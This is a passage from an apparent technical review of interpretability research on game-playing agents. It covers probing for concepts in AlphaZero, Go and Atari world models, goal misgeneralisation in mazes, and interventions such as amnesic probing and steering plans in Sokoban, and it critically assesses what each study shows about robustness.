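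The same ambiguity can arise outside games. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model in whose training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word might respond to "doctor" or to "male", and only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Both readings fit the training data equally well, so choosing between them requires testing the model on a sentence about a man who is not a doctor, or a doctor who is not a man.

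Levels that distinguish the two concepts also allow a fairer comparison of the probes, since the labels for "key" and "red" differ in them. But both concepts may be decodable, because a network that processes images could easily represent shape and colour separately. The evaluator would then still not know which concept determines the agent's behaviour. To find out, the evaluator must either intervene or observe where the agent goes.

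Researchers have seen real agents follow the wrong cue in settings including the platform game CoinRun and mazes. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) describes the closest match to the red key. Brown and Young trained agents in randomly generated mazes to reach an object of fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. Training an agent to reach a red cross had given it no reason to prefer a blue cross to a red ring, or the reverse.

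The agents nevertheless had fairly consistent preferences. Brown and Young scored each object using an agent's choices in three-quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the favoured object in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, which they attribute to the type of network. When they trained an agent on one object and then on another, it continued to favour features of the first. So two agents that have just mastered the same task can behave differently on the same distinguishing level. The study used only one type of network, and another type might favour colour. It also used only one training run for each sequence of tasks.

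### The objection that one could simply test the agent

On one view, probing adds nothing, whether or not the evaluator can foresee the shift. An evaluator who thinks of blue keys can put one in a level and watch what the agent does. This is less work than building a probe, and it tests all five premises at once, since the agent reaches the key only if its whole decision process works there. An evaluator who doesn't think of blue keys won't include them among the positions they label, so probing won't help them either.

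The best reply is that looking inside the agent can help people think of the shift. Lee and colleagues argue that researchers could examine a model's internal responses to ordinary data, look for concepts that it has entangled, and build tests that separate them. In the gridworld, an evaluator who had probed for dozens of concepts would notice that "key" and "red" share a direction, and would know to try a blue key. The evaluator would use the probe to choose behavioural tests, but would still judge robustness by how the agent behaved in them.

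This reply is weak in the gridworld case because the evaluator could have found the coincidence by comparing the labels, without examining the network. Probing is worthwhile only when it reveals something that the training data do not, such as which of many coincidences in the data the network has learned. Even then, other methods may be available. Brown and Young predicted their agents' preferences from training history, without using activations. Their model keeps ten numbers for each agent, one for each colour or shape, and updates them by simulating the agent's training. After they fitted it to agents trained on one object, it also predicted the choices of agents trained on two, and did so better than the simpler models they compared it with. However, the method needed behavioural data from many similar agents.

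Whether internal evidence leads evaluators to failures they would otherwise miss is therefore an empirical question, to be settled by forecasts made in advance. Lee and colleagues take a similar position. Their paper is an argument for treating interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, as a form of evaluation, provided that its claims meet three standards:

- *Falsifiable*: a targeted test or intervention could prove the claim wrong.
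- *Reproducible*: the same explanation turns up again across runs, and holds outside the training distribution as well as within it.
- *Predictive*: the claim specifies what the model will do under conditions that nobody has yet examined.

No action by the agent could count against the claim "the network represents keys", because that claim is not about behaviour. "The agent goes to the key whatever its colour" is falsifiable, since a single level with a blue key could refute it, and it is predictive if the evaluator commits to it before running that level. Lee and colleagues accept that falsifiability and reproducibility are not enough to settle a case like the doctor neuron. Such a case can be settled only by testing the rival readings on new data for which their predictions differ.

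The paper rates four families of methods against these standards. Probing gets "maybe" for falsifiability, a yes for reproducibility and "maybe" for predictability. None of the four meets all three standards, and methods based on attention, which show the parts of the input a model weights most heavily, meet none. The paper does not argue for its ratings of probing, so they are limited evidence. The yes for reproducibility is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own definition, because several studies have found that a probe's reading changes when the data change, even though two researchers who fit the same probe to the same activations will get nearly the same result. The "maybe" for predictability seems fair, because a probe score alone predicts no behaviour, though it can form part of a claim that does.

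### What a missing concept shows

An agent that lacks a concept experts consider essential will not necessarily fail where that concept matters. The five premises describe one route to the right action, and the agent may have another. For example, if every key in a gridworld is red, an agent that seeks red objects will collect them all without the concept "key", but it will miss a blue key.

Hammersborg and Strümke found a case like this on their 4 × 5 chess board. They expected the agent to represent being in check, since check sharply restricts the legal moves. They found only a weak trace of the concept throughout training, yet the agent learned to draw almost every game, which is the result of perfect play. They attribute the weak trace to the small board, which changes the balance of legal and illegal moves and makes the concept less useful. Their 6 × 6 agent did come to represent it.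 The draws came from the 4 × 5 agent's own games, so an opponent who steered the game towards unusual checks might still find a weakness.

Sobotka and colleagues had language models play against an opponent of one of two types, and made the type progressively harder to work out. In the hardest version, probes identified the type least accurately, sometimes barely better than chance, but the larger models chose the best reply most often. They may have acted directly on the opponent's past moves and the payoffs without working out the type. Besides difficulty, the versions also differed in how much information they gave the models.

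A failed linear probe does not show that the concept is missing, as Pálsson and Björnsson's compressed chess positions illustrated. Barin-Pacela and colleagues quantify the problem for layers in which concepts share activations. In their example, 100 of a million possible concepts are active at once. In theory, a non-linear method needs about 920 activations to recover them, and a linear one about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,000 in each layer, which is enough for the non-linear method but far too few for the linear one.

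The way researchers prepare the activations can also hide a concept. Theodoridis and colleagues first averaged each layer's activations over the whole image, and their probes could hardly detect which of the truck's indicators was on in the part of the model that processes images. When they averaged the left and right halves separately, the score for one model at five metres rose to about 85 per cent, on a scale where guessing scores 0. Averaging over the whole image had removed the information carried by the arrangement of the activations. A chess probe that averaged over the board would lose the location of a threat in the same way.

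A negative result from a linear probe is more convincing if a more flexible probe also fails. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark for concept probes in language models, finds that both linear and non-linear probes stay near chance on its hardest concepts, so the linear probe's simplicity cannot explain the failure. Probing the last layer can also make a negative result more convincing. In the models that Theodoridis and colleagues studied, only a linear step separates that layer from the answer, so anything in the layer that influences the answer must do so linearly.

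That second check suits a model whose answer is the concept itself, such as "left" or "right", but it transfers poorly to a chess agent, whose output is a move. The network may use "in check" in its middle layers to rule out illegal moves and no longer represent it separately by the last layer. A probe there would then miss a concept the network had used.

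## Probing studies of agents that play board and video games

Most probing studies of game-playing agents are observational. Researchers read concepts from an agent's activations, but they don't alter the activations or test the agent on new problems. The results show which information can easily be read from a network, and sometimes how this differs between agents, stages of training or kinds of position. None of the studies below predicted how an agent would fail and then checked the prediction, so they provide only indirect evidence about robustness.

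### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues set the pattern for these studies with a paper published in its final form in 2022. They probed AlphaZero's network for chess concepts over a million steps of training. The concepts ranged from a pawn pinned to its king to the total score that Stockfish 8 gives a position.

For many concepts, the probes had low accuracy until about 32,000 training steps. After that, accuracy rose with depth over the first ten or so layers and then levelled off. The probe for Stockfish's total score reached an r² above 0.75, which McGrath and colleagues found surprisingly high. Accuracy in predicting whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move kept rising through the network, which suggests that the network computes some consequences of the next move without using the search.

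Several other concepts, mostly about pawns, were almost unreadable in every layer, possibly because the L1 penalty is larger for concepts that involve many pieces. Threats were easiest to read in an early layer and much harder to read in later ones. McGrath and colleagues think the network uses such information in intermediate steps and then drops it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

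In 12 of the positions counted as probe errors, the probe's prediction was far more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a half-finished exchange because the search will play it out, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to account for the exchange. The labels were probably at fault, so an evaluator who counted these errors as gaps in the agent's knowledge would probably have been wrong.

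McGrath and colleagues also examined how the concepts relate to the network's value estimate *v*. They fitted a model of the form

v ≈ tanh(**w** · **c** + b),

where **c** lists the concept values for a position, **w** holds their weights, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. When **c** contained only differences in piece counts, the weights settled near the piece values that human players use. With broader concepts, material gained weight early in training, while king safety, mobility and threats gained most of theirs from 32,000 steps onwards. Imbalance, Stockfish's adjustment for particular combinations of pieces, received almost no weight, although probes could read it from early layers. It appears to be a decodable concept with no direct role in the evaluation.

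There is some evidence that these internal changes accompany changes in play. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, assessed games between checkpoints before seeing the other results. The version at 32,000 steps had won all 100 of its games against the version at 16,000, which Kramnik attributed to the earlier version's crude grasp of material. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, he saw the most improvement in king safety. This order, material before king safety, matches that of the weights. But Kramnik was explaining finished games of ordinary chess, in which the later version was somewhat better at everything. Nobody used the weights to predict the result of a game.

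Knowing an agent's concepts may also not be enough to predict its moves. When McGrath and colleagues repeated the training, the concepts developed in much the same way, but the preferred opening moves differed. In one position from the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, networks from two of four training runs gave a knight move about 90 per cent probability, while the other two gave it less than 8 per cent and strongly preferred a pawn move. Many strong players consider the two moves equally good, so neither preference is a weakness. However, an evaluator with only the concept scores could hardly have predicted which move a given network would favour.

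### Near-perfect play with a weak concept

Hammersborg and Strümke's agent for a 4 × 5 board played 25,000 training games and their agent for a 6 × 6 board played 200,000, compared with an estimated 44 million for AlphaZero. The 6 × 6 agent's network was also wider and had skip connections, which the 4 × 5 agent's network lacked. They probed for four concepts: being in check, having more pieces than the opponent, being able to capture the opponent's queen, and a threat of checkmate.

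The definition of the last concept is ambiguous. A table in the paper describes it as "Checkmate is available", while the figure captions describe it as the opponent being able to checkmate in one move. An evaluator would need to know which of the two the probe measured, because an agent that detects its own winning chances might still overlook danger to its king.

In the 4 × 5 agent, probes could detect the concept of having more pieces first, followed by the threat to the queen at around 30 training iterations and the checkmate threat at around 50. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that early in training an agent wins largely by accident. Having more pieces makes such accidents more likely, which would explain why concepts linked to material appear first. The scores for all four concepts levelled off after about 100 iterations, and probes could still detect the concept of being in check only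 faintly.

An evaluator who treated check as an essential concept would have marked this agent down, although it drew almost all of its games. The agent's weak representation of check did no visible harm, perhaps because a linear probe understated it or because the search made the concept unnecessary. In programs like AlphaZero, the search considers only legal moves, so it never leaves the king in check, even if the network gives such a move a high probability. If the small agent works the same way, its network had little need to represent check separately.

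The agent's draws against itself show only that neither side exploited the other's mistakes. Hammersborg and Strümke could in principle use their search of the full game tree to grade the agent's move in every position where it is in check, but they do not report doing so. Such a test would show directly whether the weak concept leads to worse moves.

In the 6 × 6 agent, probes could detect check mainly in the first and last layers, and the score was still improving late in training. Hammersborg and Strümke consider the last layers a natural place for it because check immediately restricts the available moves. Probes could detect two of the other concepts before training began, so the untrained network would have passed half of this four-concept test while choosing moves more or less at random.

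### Concepts when the starting position changes

All of those probes were tested on positions much like their training positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing robustness by using Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start but is otherwise almost the same as standard chess. The paper studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that chooses moves without search and did not learn by self-play. The model plays standard chess at about 2750 Elo, which is grandmaster level, but its strength in Chess960 is closer to an amateur's.

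For standard chess, the researchers used an existing collection of 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by strategic theme. For Chess960, they had experts label 240 positions, 40 for each of six concepts. The table gives the percentage accuracy of their best-performing type of probe.

| Concept | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
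| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 68.7 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2 | 72.9 | 74.6 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 65.6 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 76.5 |

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract understanding. In their abstract they report a drop of 10 to 20 per cent across all methods, but the drops for this type of probe are between 4 and 11 percentage points. An outdated probe could explain such a drop, but retraining on Chess960 positions mostly did not restore the accuracy, as the last column shows, which counts against that explanation. However, the retrained probes had very few examples to learn from and 1,024 activations each to select from, so the low scores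 in that column may reflect the small sample as much as the model.

In Chess960, the probe score for control of the centre fell by only about four points, and no concept's score fell by more than about eleven, yet the model's play dropped from grandmaster strength to near amateur level. An evaluator who saw only the probe scores would have expected a much milder decline. Lomasov and colleagues did not check whether the model played worst in the positions where the probes failed, so the study does not show whether the two declines have a common cause.

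They also found that accuracy fell from 70–85 per cent in early layers to 50–65 per cent by layer 15, which they interpret as a drift towards "alien" representations. McGrath and colleagues saw a similar fall for some concepts in AlphaZero and offered a simpler explanation, that the network had finished using the information.

### Go terms from human commentary

A programmer can define check in chess exactly, but many of expert players' ideas have no agreed definition. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) took their labels from written comments on games of Go. They collected about 10,000 games that volunteers had annotated for weaker players, with 458,182 comments on the full-sized games. For each position, a probe used the agent's activations to predict whether the comment contained a given Go term, such as *atari*, a threat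 to capture stones on the next move. They chose the 30 most common terms and used 60 ordinary words as controls. They also wrote rules to detect four patterns directly on the board, including walls and ladders.

A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random position whose comment has the word above a random position whose comment lacks it, so guessing scores 0.5. The rule-based patterns averaged 0.96 in one agent and 0.98 in the other, and were easiest to read in early layers. The terms from the comments averaged 0.68 and 0.70, and were easiest to read in later layers. "Pincer", an attack on a stone near the corner, scored 0.91 in both agents, while *atari* scored 0.69 and 0.73.

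Tomlin and colleagues attribute the lower averages largely to the labels. Commentators often don't mention an obvious *atari*, and they mention things that never happened in the game. The probes therefore predict what a person would choose to mention, which is only loosely related to what is on the board. One of the control words, "opponents", scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than *atari* or *ko* (a repeating capture), presumably because it tends to appear with certain Go situations.

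One of the two agents had learned by imitating 228,000 games and played at the level of a good amateur. The other, ELF OpenGo, had learned by reinforcement and was much stronger. Yet their scores across the words had a correlation of 0.97, and ELF OpenGo was only slightly ahead on most words. A concept profile that barely separates two agents so different in strength is unlikely to reveal a narrow weakness in either.

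Probing ordinary positions also does not show how well an agent distinguishes a concept from things that resemble it. Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, tested this with LoGos, a language model that recommends and explains Go moves. They first trained it further on Tomlin and colleagues' commentary, with added labels. They then built 1,000 pairs of positions that differ only in the location of one stone, so that the same move gives *atari* in one position but not the other. They used the model's stated answers instead of probes. The model labelled both positions correctly in 14.6 per cent of pairs and answered *atari* for both in 58.1 per cent.

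These errors were associated with poor judgement of moves. In the positions where the move did not give *atari*, a strong Go program estimated that the move had about a 5 per cent chance of winning, against 49 per cent for a better alternative. When LoGos wrongly labelled the move *atari* and clearly preferred one of the two moves, it preferred the poor one 90.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent when the label was right. This is some evidence that an agent's errors about a concept can help predict its errors in play. However, Chen and colleagues did not test whether the label influences the preference, and LoGos showed a clear preference in only about a tenth of cases or fewer.

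### Learned simulators of video games

In video games, an agent usually receives pixels, so it must infer where the objects are. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two *world models*, which are networks that learn to simulate a game. A world model predicts the next frame from recent frames and an action. A separate network, the policy, can then practise inside the simulation instead of the real game.

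IRIS turns each frame into a 4 × 4 grid of tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 512, and a ten-layer transformer predicts the tokens that follow. DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image. Zhang ran 10,000 frames each of the Atari games Breakout and Pong through both models, and took the true positions of the ball and paddles from the console's memory. The table shows the r² of linear probes for Breakout, using the best layer of each model.

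| Quantity | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The ball's position is much easier for a linear probe to read from either model than from the pixels. Results for the paddle and the score are not very informative, because a linear probe can already read both from the pixels. In IRIS, most of the improvement appears before the transformer, as a probe on the tokenizer already reaches an r² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position. In Pong, which has a simpler screen, linear probes read the ball's position with an r² of at least 0.95 in both models.

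A negative r² means the probe did worse than always predicting the average. With shuffled labels, Zhang's probes scored about −0.5, while Hammersborg and Strümke's scored about zero. On an untrained model, Zhang's probes scored −1.14 even for the paddle, which is plainly visible in the pixels. Zhang's probes were probably fitting noise in their training frames. The controls are therefore weaker evidence than they appear to be, and the gap between −1.31 and 0.85 overstates how much the models have computed.

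In DIAMOND, the score can also depend heavily on the type of probe. In one of its later stages, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout scored −0.27, while a small neural network probe scored 0.91.

Zhang went beyond reading the activations and changed them. At layer 5 of IRIS, the intervention replaced the activations **h** with

**h′** = **h** + α**ŵ**,

where **ŵ** is the probe's direction for, say, the ball's horizontal position, and α sets the size of the push. Zhang then measured how far the predicted probabilities of the next tokens moved. The correlation between the size of the push and the size of the change was about 0.97 for the ball and for the paddle. At the same α, pushes along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as pushes along the ball's.

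Zhang takes this correlation as confirmation that the model uses these representations. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because a bigger push in almost any direction would disturb the predictions more. The paper reports no comparison with random directions. It also doesn't report whether a push towards "ball further right" made the simulated ball appear further right. If it did, that would be much stronger evidence that the direction has that meaning.

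A further experiment replaced the grid's tokens one at a time. Replacing the token that covered the score and some of the bricks had the largest effect, changing about half of the predicted tokens. The tokens ranked in nearly the same order of importance whether they were replaced with zeros, an average or a random entry.

Zhang did not probe the policy, which chooses the actions, or record its moves. Even flawless results would therefore describe only the simulator, which might track the ball accurately while the policy misses it. A policy that practises in a simulation with a misplaced ball may learn bad habits, but establishing this would require watching the policy play. Researchers have intervened on the activations of a network that does choose moves, in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The frames in Zhang's study also came from the ordinary games, with no change to the colours, speed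 or layout, so the study does not test robustness even for the simulators.

Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a small language model on more than two million simulated poker hands. A linear probe identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair, about 80 per cent of the time, and a non-linear probe about 98 per cent. The player's chance of winning, which depends on unrevealed cards, was harder to predict, and the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with the simulated odds. The model was trained to predict records of play and received no reward for winning, so the probes show what helps to predict a game rather than what a good player relies on.

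### Concepts that nobody has named

In every study described so far, the researchers chose the concepts in advance. McGrath and colleagues noticed that this left much of AlphaZero unexplained. The human concepts they tested mostly became readable in the earlier layers, and they could not interpret most of the patterns they found in the later ones. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts in those later layers without starting from a human list.

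They began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. In each position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero chooses and others that it considers and rejects. If an idea lies behind the choice, its trace should be stronger in the activations along the chosen line. The researchers therefore looked for a direction **v** in the activations that minimises

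‖**v**‖₁, subject to **v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ at every step *t*,

where **z**⁺ₜ and **z**⁻ₜ are the activations *t* moves into the chosen and the rejected line. Minimising the sum of absolute weights keeps the concept simple. In practice the inequality needs some margin, since a vector of zeros would otherwise qualify. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

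This procedure yields many directions, most of them useless, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. They took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. A concept passed if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second kept only concepts that could be reconstructed better from directions taken from AlphaZero's games than from directions taken from human games. It removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving about 17 in every 1,000 candidates.

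Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and then solved new puzzles built on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its continuations and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

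In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed the bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had picked. The weakness later made it worthwhile to sacrifice the queen for two lesser pieces. The grandmasters described some of these ideas as new or "not natural".

The experiment was small and had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty and that the lesson may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. The results are reasonable evidence that AlphaZero's choices reflect some regularities that strong players do not normally use, but weaker evidence that each direction corresponds to one distinct idea.

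An evaluator's concept list will probably be incomplete if it is drawn from human expertise, especially for the strongest agents. Probes for "king safety" and "material" could both work perfectly while an unlisted concept leads the agent to give up its queen. Adding the discovered concepts to the list is difficult because, without a definition, nobody can write a program to label new positions. The evaluator has only a direction in the activations and a set of examples.

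The method also does not distinguish AlphaZero's insights from its errors. The student network and the grandmasters scored a point whenever they chose the same move as AlphaZero, whether or not that move was best, so a mistaken habit that AlphaZero followed consistently could also pass the teaching test. This hardly matters in ordinary positions, where AlphaZero is rarely wrong, but it matters a great deal when searching for the unusual positions where it fails, such as the computer-defeating puzzles that Zahavy and colleagues used.

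Outside researchers cannot repeat the analysis on AlphaZero because they lack access to it. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) gives this as a reason to study Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned in a similar way. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends Schut and colleagues' approach to Leela Chess Zero.

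Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke a recent Leela network down into thousands of simpler components, called features, and worked out what some of them respond to. They checked each interpretation against a rule. A feature for the player's own pawns matched its rule perfectly. When a feature for checkmate threats by the opponent's queen was active, its rule held 67 per cent of the time, but the feature was active in only 10 per cent of the cases the rule covers. An evaluator who relied on the name "checkmate threat" would expect this feature to respond to far more threats than it does, although other features may respond to the rest.

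Lin and colleagues also traced a mistake by the network. In one position, White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen. Playing without search, the network gave that move a probability of 28.8 per cent and preferred a pawn capture at 35.8 per cent. The researchers suppressed features one at a time, observed how the move probabilities changed, and linked the mistake to features that put too much weight on defence around another pawn. This is closer to what an evaluator wants than a list of concepts, because it connects something inside the network to a particular mistake. However, the researchers already knew that the network went wrong in this position, and they did not use the features to find other such positions.

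## Experiments that remove or alter a concept

A probe's score alone cannot show whether an agent uses a concept, because a probe can detect information that the later layers don't use. Researchers also have to alter the concept's representation in the network, as Lin and colleagues did when they suppressed features in a chess network, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

Researchers can train a new agent on data without the concept and compare its play with the original's, or they can change the original agent's activations while it runs. Retraining takes a lot of compute and produces a different agent from the one under evaluation. Changing the activations tests the original agent, but may put it in an internal state that no real position would produce.

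### Erasing a concept from the activations

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, deleted grammatical properties from the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They fitted a linear probe for a property, deleted the direction the probe relied on, and fitted another probe to what was left. They stopped when no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. If **ŵ** is a probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the deletion replaces the activations **h** with

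**h** − (**ŵ** · **h**)**ŵ**.

For example, if a layer has two activations, (3, 4), and the probe reads only the first, the deletion leaves (0, 4).

Deleting directions harms a model somewhat, whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted an equal number of random directions for comparison. The unaltered model predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly. The table gives percentages.

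| Property | Probe accuracy | Words correct without the property | Words correct without random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation between words | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

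Probes decoded phrase boundaries far more accurately than the 59 per cent expected from guessing, yet deleting the boundaries did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion, although six cases are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the task. The figures above come from tests in which the input included the word the model had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, deleting phrase boundaries lowered the model's accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points.

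A bigger problem is that the method deletes so much. For grammatical relations it removed 738 directions, and BERT has only 768 activations for each word. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties. For two of them, random deletion did more damage than deleting the property, so the comparison gave no evidence that the model used either one. They then tried two more precise methods, which delete only one direction for each label. After they deleted part of speech, which has 45 labels, the model still predicted 65.4 per cent of words correctly with one method and 71.0 per cent with the other, compared with about 94 per cent after random deletion. The model seems to use part of speech, but the original method greatly exaggerated how much its predictions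 depend on it.

If deleting a concept does not change the agent's behavior, the network may still use that concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that the network may hold the same information elsewhere or compute the same answer in another way. For example, if "in check" is deleted from one layer of a chess network, the next layer might recompute it from the positions of the pieces.

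### Training a chess network without a concept

Pálsson and Björnsson trained one version of Stockfish's small evaluation network on a full set of positions. They trained six restricted versions on the same set, each without any position that contained a particular concept. The largest cut removed less than 14 per cent of the data. To measure the effect, they had each restricted version play 9,000 games against the full version, 3,000 at each of three search depths.

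| Concept withheld from training | Win rate (%) | Elo loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only one side has a queen | 45.51 | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 46.91 | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 48.33 | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 48.57 | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 49.04 | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five pawns stand on dark squares | 49.74 | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

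Pálsson and Björnsson included the last concept because they expected it to be irrelevant, and its Elo loss is within the margin of error. The other results largely agree with chess literature, which values a pair of bishops more than a pair of knights because two bishops together cover squares of both colours.

To check that the retraining had changed what they intended, the researchers estimated the value each network assigned to each type of piece. The network trained without lone queens valued the queen about half a pawn less than the full network did. The network trained without the bishop pair undervalued the second bishop, while the one trained without the knight pair overvalued the second knight.

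They then probed each network's second layer using a million positions from online games. In the full network, probe accuracy was highest for the queen and lowest for the five pawns. But it was almost identical for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although withholding the bishops lowered Elo more than twice as much as withholding the knights. An evaluator with only these probe scores would have considered the two concepts equally important.

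In the restricted networks, probe accuracy fell noticeably for the queen and the bishop pair when training had excluded them, but stayed about the same for the less important concepts. A probe could therefore detect a knight-pair advantage even in a network that had never trained on one. The number of knights is easy to recover from the input, and this early layer apparently passes it on whether or not the network has learned the value of a knight pair.

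Pálsson and Björnsson compared several ways of predicting a concept's Elo loss from probe scores. The table shows the correlation for each.

| Type of probe | Accuracy on the full network | Fall in accuracy when training excludes the concept | Gain in accuracy over an untrained network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Decision tree | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

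The rise from 0.69 to 0.92 looks substantial, but it comes from only six concepts. The usual 95 per cent interval for a correlation *r* based on *n* cases is

tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96/√(n − 3)).

With six cases, the 95% confidence interval for the linear probe's correlation of 0.69 runs from about −0.28 to 0.96, so the result is compatible with no relationship. The interval for the second measure's correlation of 0.92 runs from about 0.43 to 0.99, and the two intervals overlap too much to establish that the second measure is better. Both intervals also assume a random sample, but Pálsson and Björnsson deliberately chose concepts ranging from essential to irrelevant, which tends to raise a correlation.

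They also predicted each concept's Elo loss from the data on the other five. Predictions based on the linear probe's accuracy were off by 9.6 Elo points on average, only slightly better than the 10.2 from guessing the average loss of the other five concepts. Combining the neural probe with retraining reduced the error to 3.7, but an evaluator who has already trained the restricted network can measure the loss directly by playing that network against the full one.

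The experiment also bears on robustness, because the restricted networks had to play positions of a kind missing from their training. The network that had never seen a lone queen lost only 31.6 Elo points. Perhaps it learned the queen's value from other positions, such as those with two queens against one, or perhaps the search made up for its errors. But an Elo loss is an average, so failing to learn a concept that matters only in rare positions would barely change it.

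These results may not carry over to agents like AlphaZero, which learn by self-play. This network learned from a fixed collection of positions and evaluations generated by another program, Leela Chess Zero, so researchers could delete some positions without affecting the rest. A self-play agent generates its own training positions, so withholding some would also change which others it later encounters. Pálsson and Björnsson add that deleting positions may remove other useful knowledge along with the concept.

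### Steering an agent's plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned by trial and error on 8 × 8 levels with four boxes. The agent has no separate search procedure. Its network has three main layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square, and the network updates these numbers three times before each move.

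The researchers probed for two concepts that apply to individual squares. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The labels come from what the agent goes on to do, so a successful probe predicts the agent's own behaviour, unlike a probe for "in check".

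A linear probe that read only the network's 32 numbers for a square did far better than a baseline probe given the raw board. Adding the eight surrounding squares barely helped this probe but helped the baseline considerably. The network therefore seems to store its plan for a square at that square. When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions on the board, the directions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

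To test whether the agent follows these plans, they altered them. If **g** stands for the 32 numbers at a square and **w**ₖ for the probe's weights for direction *k*, the intervention replaces **g** with

**g′** = **g** + **w**ₖ.

The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. During play, they added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An attempt succeeded only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. They made 200 levels to test the agent's own route and 200 to test the route of a box, by rotating and reflecting 25 designs of each kind. As a control, they added vectors of similar length from probes with random weights. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

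| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

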